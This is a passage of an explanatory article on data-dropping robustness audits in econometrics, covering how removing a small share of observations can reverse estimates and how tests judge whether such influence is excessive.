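The economic growth study tests whether dictatorships exaggerate their growth figures. It reported that reversing its result required removing at least 5% of the data. The audits show that removing 2.8% is enough, but removing 0.7% is not. For the Medicaid outcomes, the smallest set found to reverse the sign is more than three times the proved minimum. For self-rated health, the smallest share of respondents whose removal reverses the sign is therefore known only to lie between 0.3% and 1.1%.

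Konrad and Kuschnig's 2026 algorithm can find the worst set for every number of removals k with little computation, subject to the fixed adjustments described above. In the Mongolian microcredit trial, the worst set changes abruptly at one value of k. The greedy search cannot put observations back, so from that point on it finds sets with a clearly smaller effect. In most of their other data sets, it chose different observations from the exact method but came close to the same total effect.

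### What sensitivity to a few observations means

Broderick and colleagues argue that a finding can depend on 1% of the data even when the model and data are sound, though one reading of such dependence is that the finding is unreliable. They show that the largest change in the estimate from removing a small share of the sample is roughly the product of two numbers. The first, which they call noise, is the standard error multiplied by √n. The second depends mainly on the share removed, and is 0.0266 for a share of 1% if the influences follow a normal distribution.

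Removing 1% of the data therefore reverses the sign of any estimate that is less than about 0.0266√n standard errors from zero. With 23,000 observations, this threshold is four standard errors, so an estimate of 3.5 standard errors would be highly significant but would fail the audit, even if the model were exactly right and every record correct. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the standard error shrinks while the change in the estimate from removing the worst 1% stays the same. The audit's result depends on how large the estimated effect is compared with the variation between individuals.

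A failed audit is thus weak evidence of error, but better evidence about how far a result will carry over to other populations. Standard errors measure only the uncertainty from random sampling. If 1% of people are missing for reasons related to the outcome, or if the policy will apply to a slightly different population, the worst-case removal is the more relevant figure, though a pessimistic one. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but to claim less generality for them.

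When profits are heavy-tailed, a few very large profits or losses can dominate a comparison of averages, as in Mexico. These extreme values also inflate the standard error, so the usual analysis already accounts for part of the problem. Broderick and colleagues fitted a model designed for heavy-tailed profits to all seven microcredit trials together, but removing at most 0.2% of the households still reversed the sign of its average effects.

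Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) test whether the most influential set has more influence than chance would produce. The largest influence in a sample is a maximum over many sets, so rules designed for a typical observation are too strict. They prove that, for sets of fixed size, the largest influence follows a heavy-tailed distribution if the features or errors have heavy tails, and a lighter-tailed one otherwise. To apply the test, they split the rest of the data into blocks, find the largest influence in each, and use these values to estimate how large a maximum to expect.

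Larger changes are not always the ones classified as excessive. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 people reversed the sign of a coefficient for a small racial category, but this was within the test's normal range. Removing a different 17 only halved the coefficient, yet that change was excessive (p = 0.019). In the Boston data, six tracts accounted for most of the estimated effect of crime on house prices. Their influence was excessive even after allowing for the heavy tail of the crime figures (p = 0.001).

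Konrad and Kuschnig say the test settles a dispute over whether rugged terrain has helped African economies. The Seychelles alone have an excessive influence on that result (p < 0.001). The test depends on assumptions, including that features and errors are independent. It also uses a greedy search within each block, and if that search misses the largest influence, ordinary sets will look excessively influential. The test also measures something different from the audit. The influence of the 77 law students may be statistically unremarkable, but the sign of the coefficient still depends on fewer than 0.4% of the records.

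Neither approach explains why an observation is influential, and finding out can require looking at the record itself. In measurements of 1,295 saltmarsh sparrows, including two of the birds turns a negligible relation between head and leg length into a strong one. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect data entry errors, because swapping one bird's two measurements would make them ordinary.
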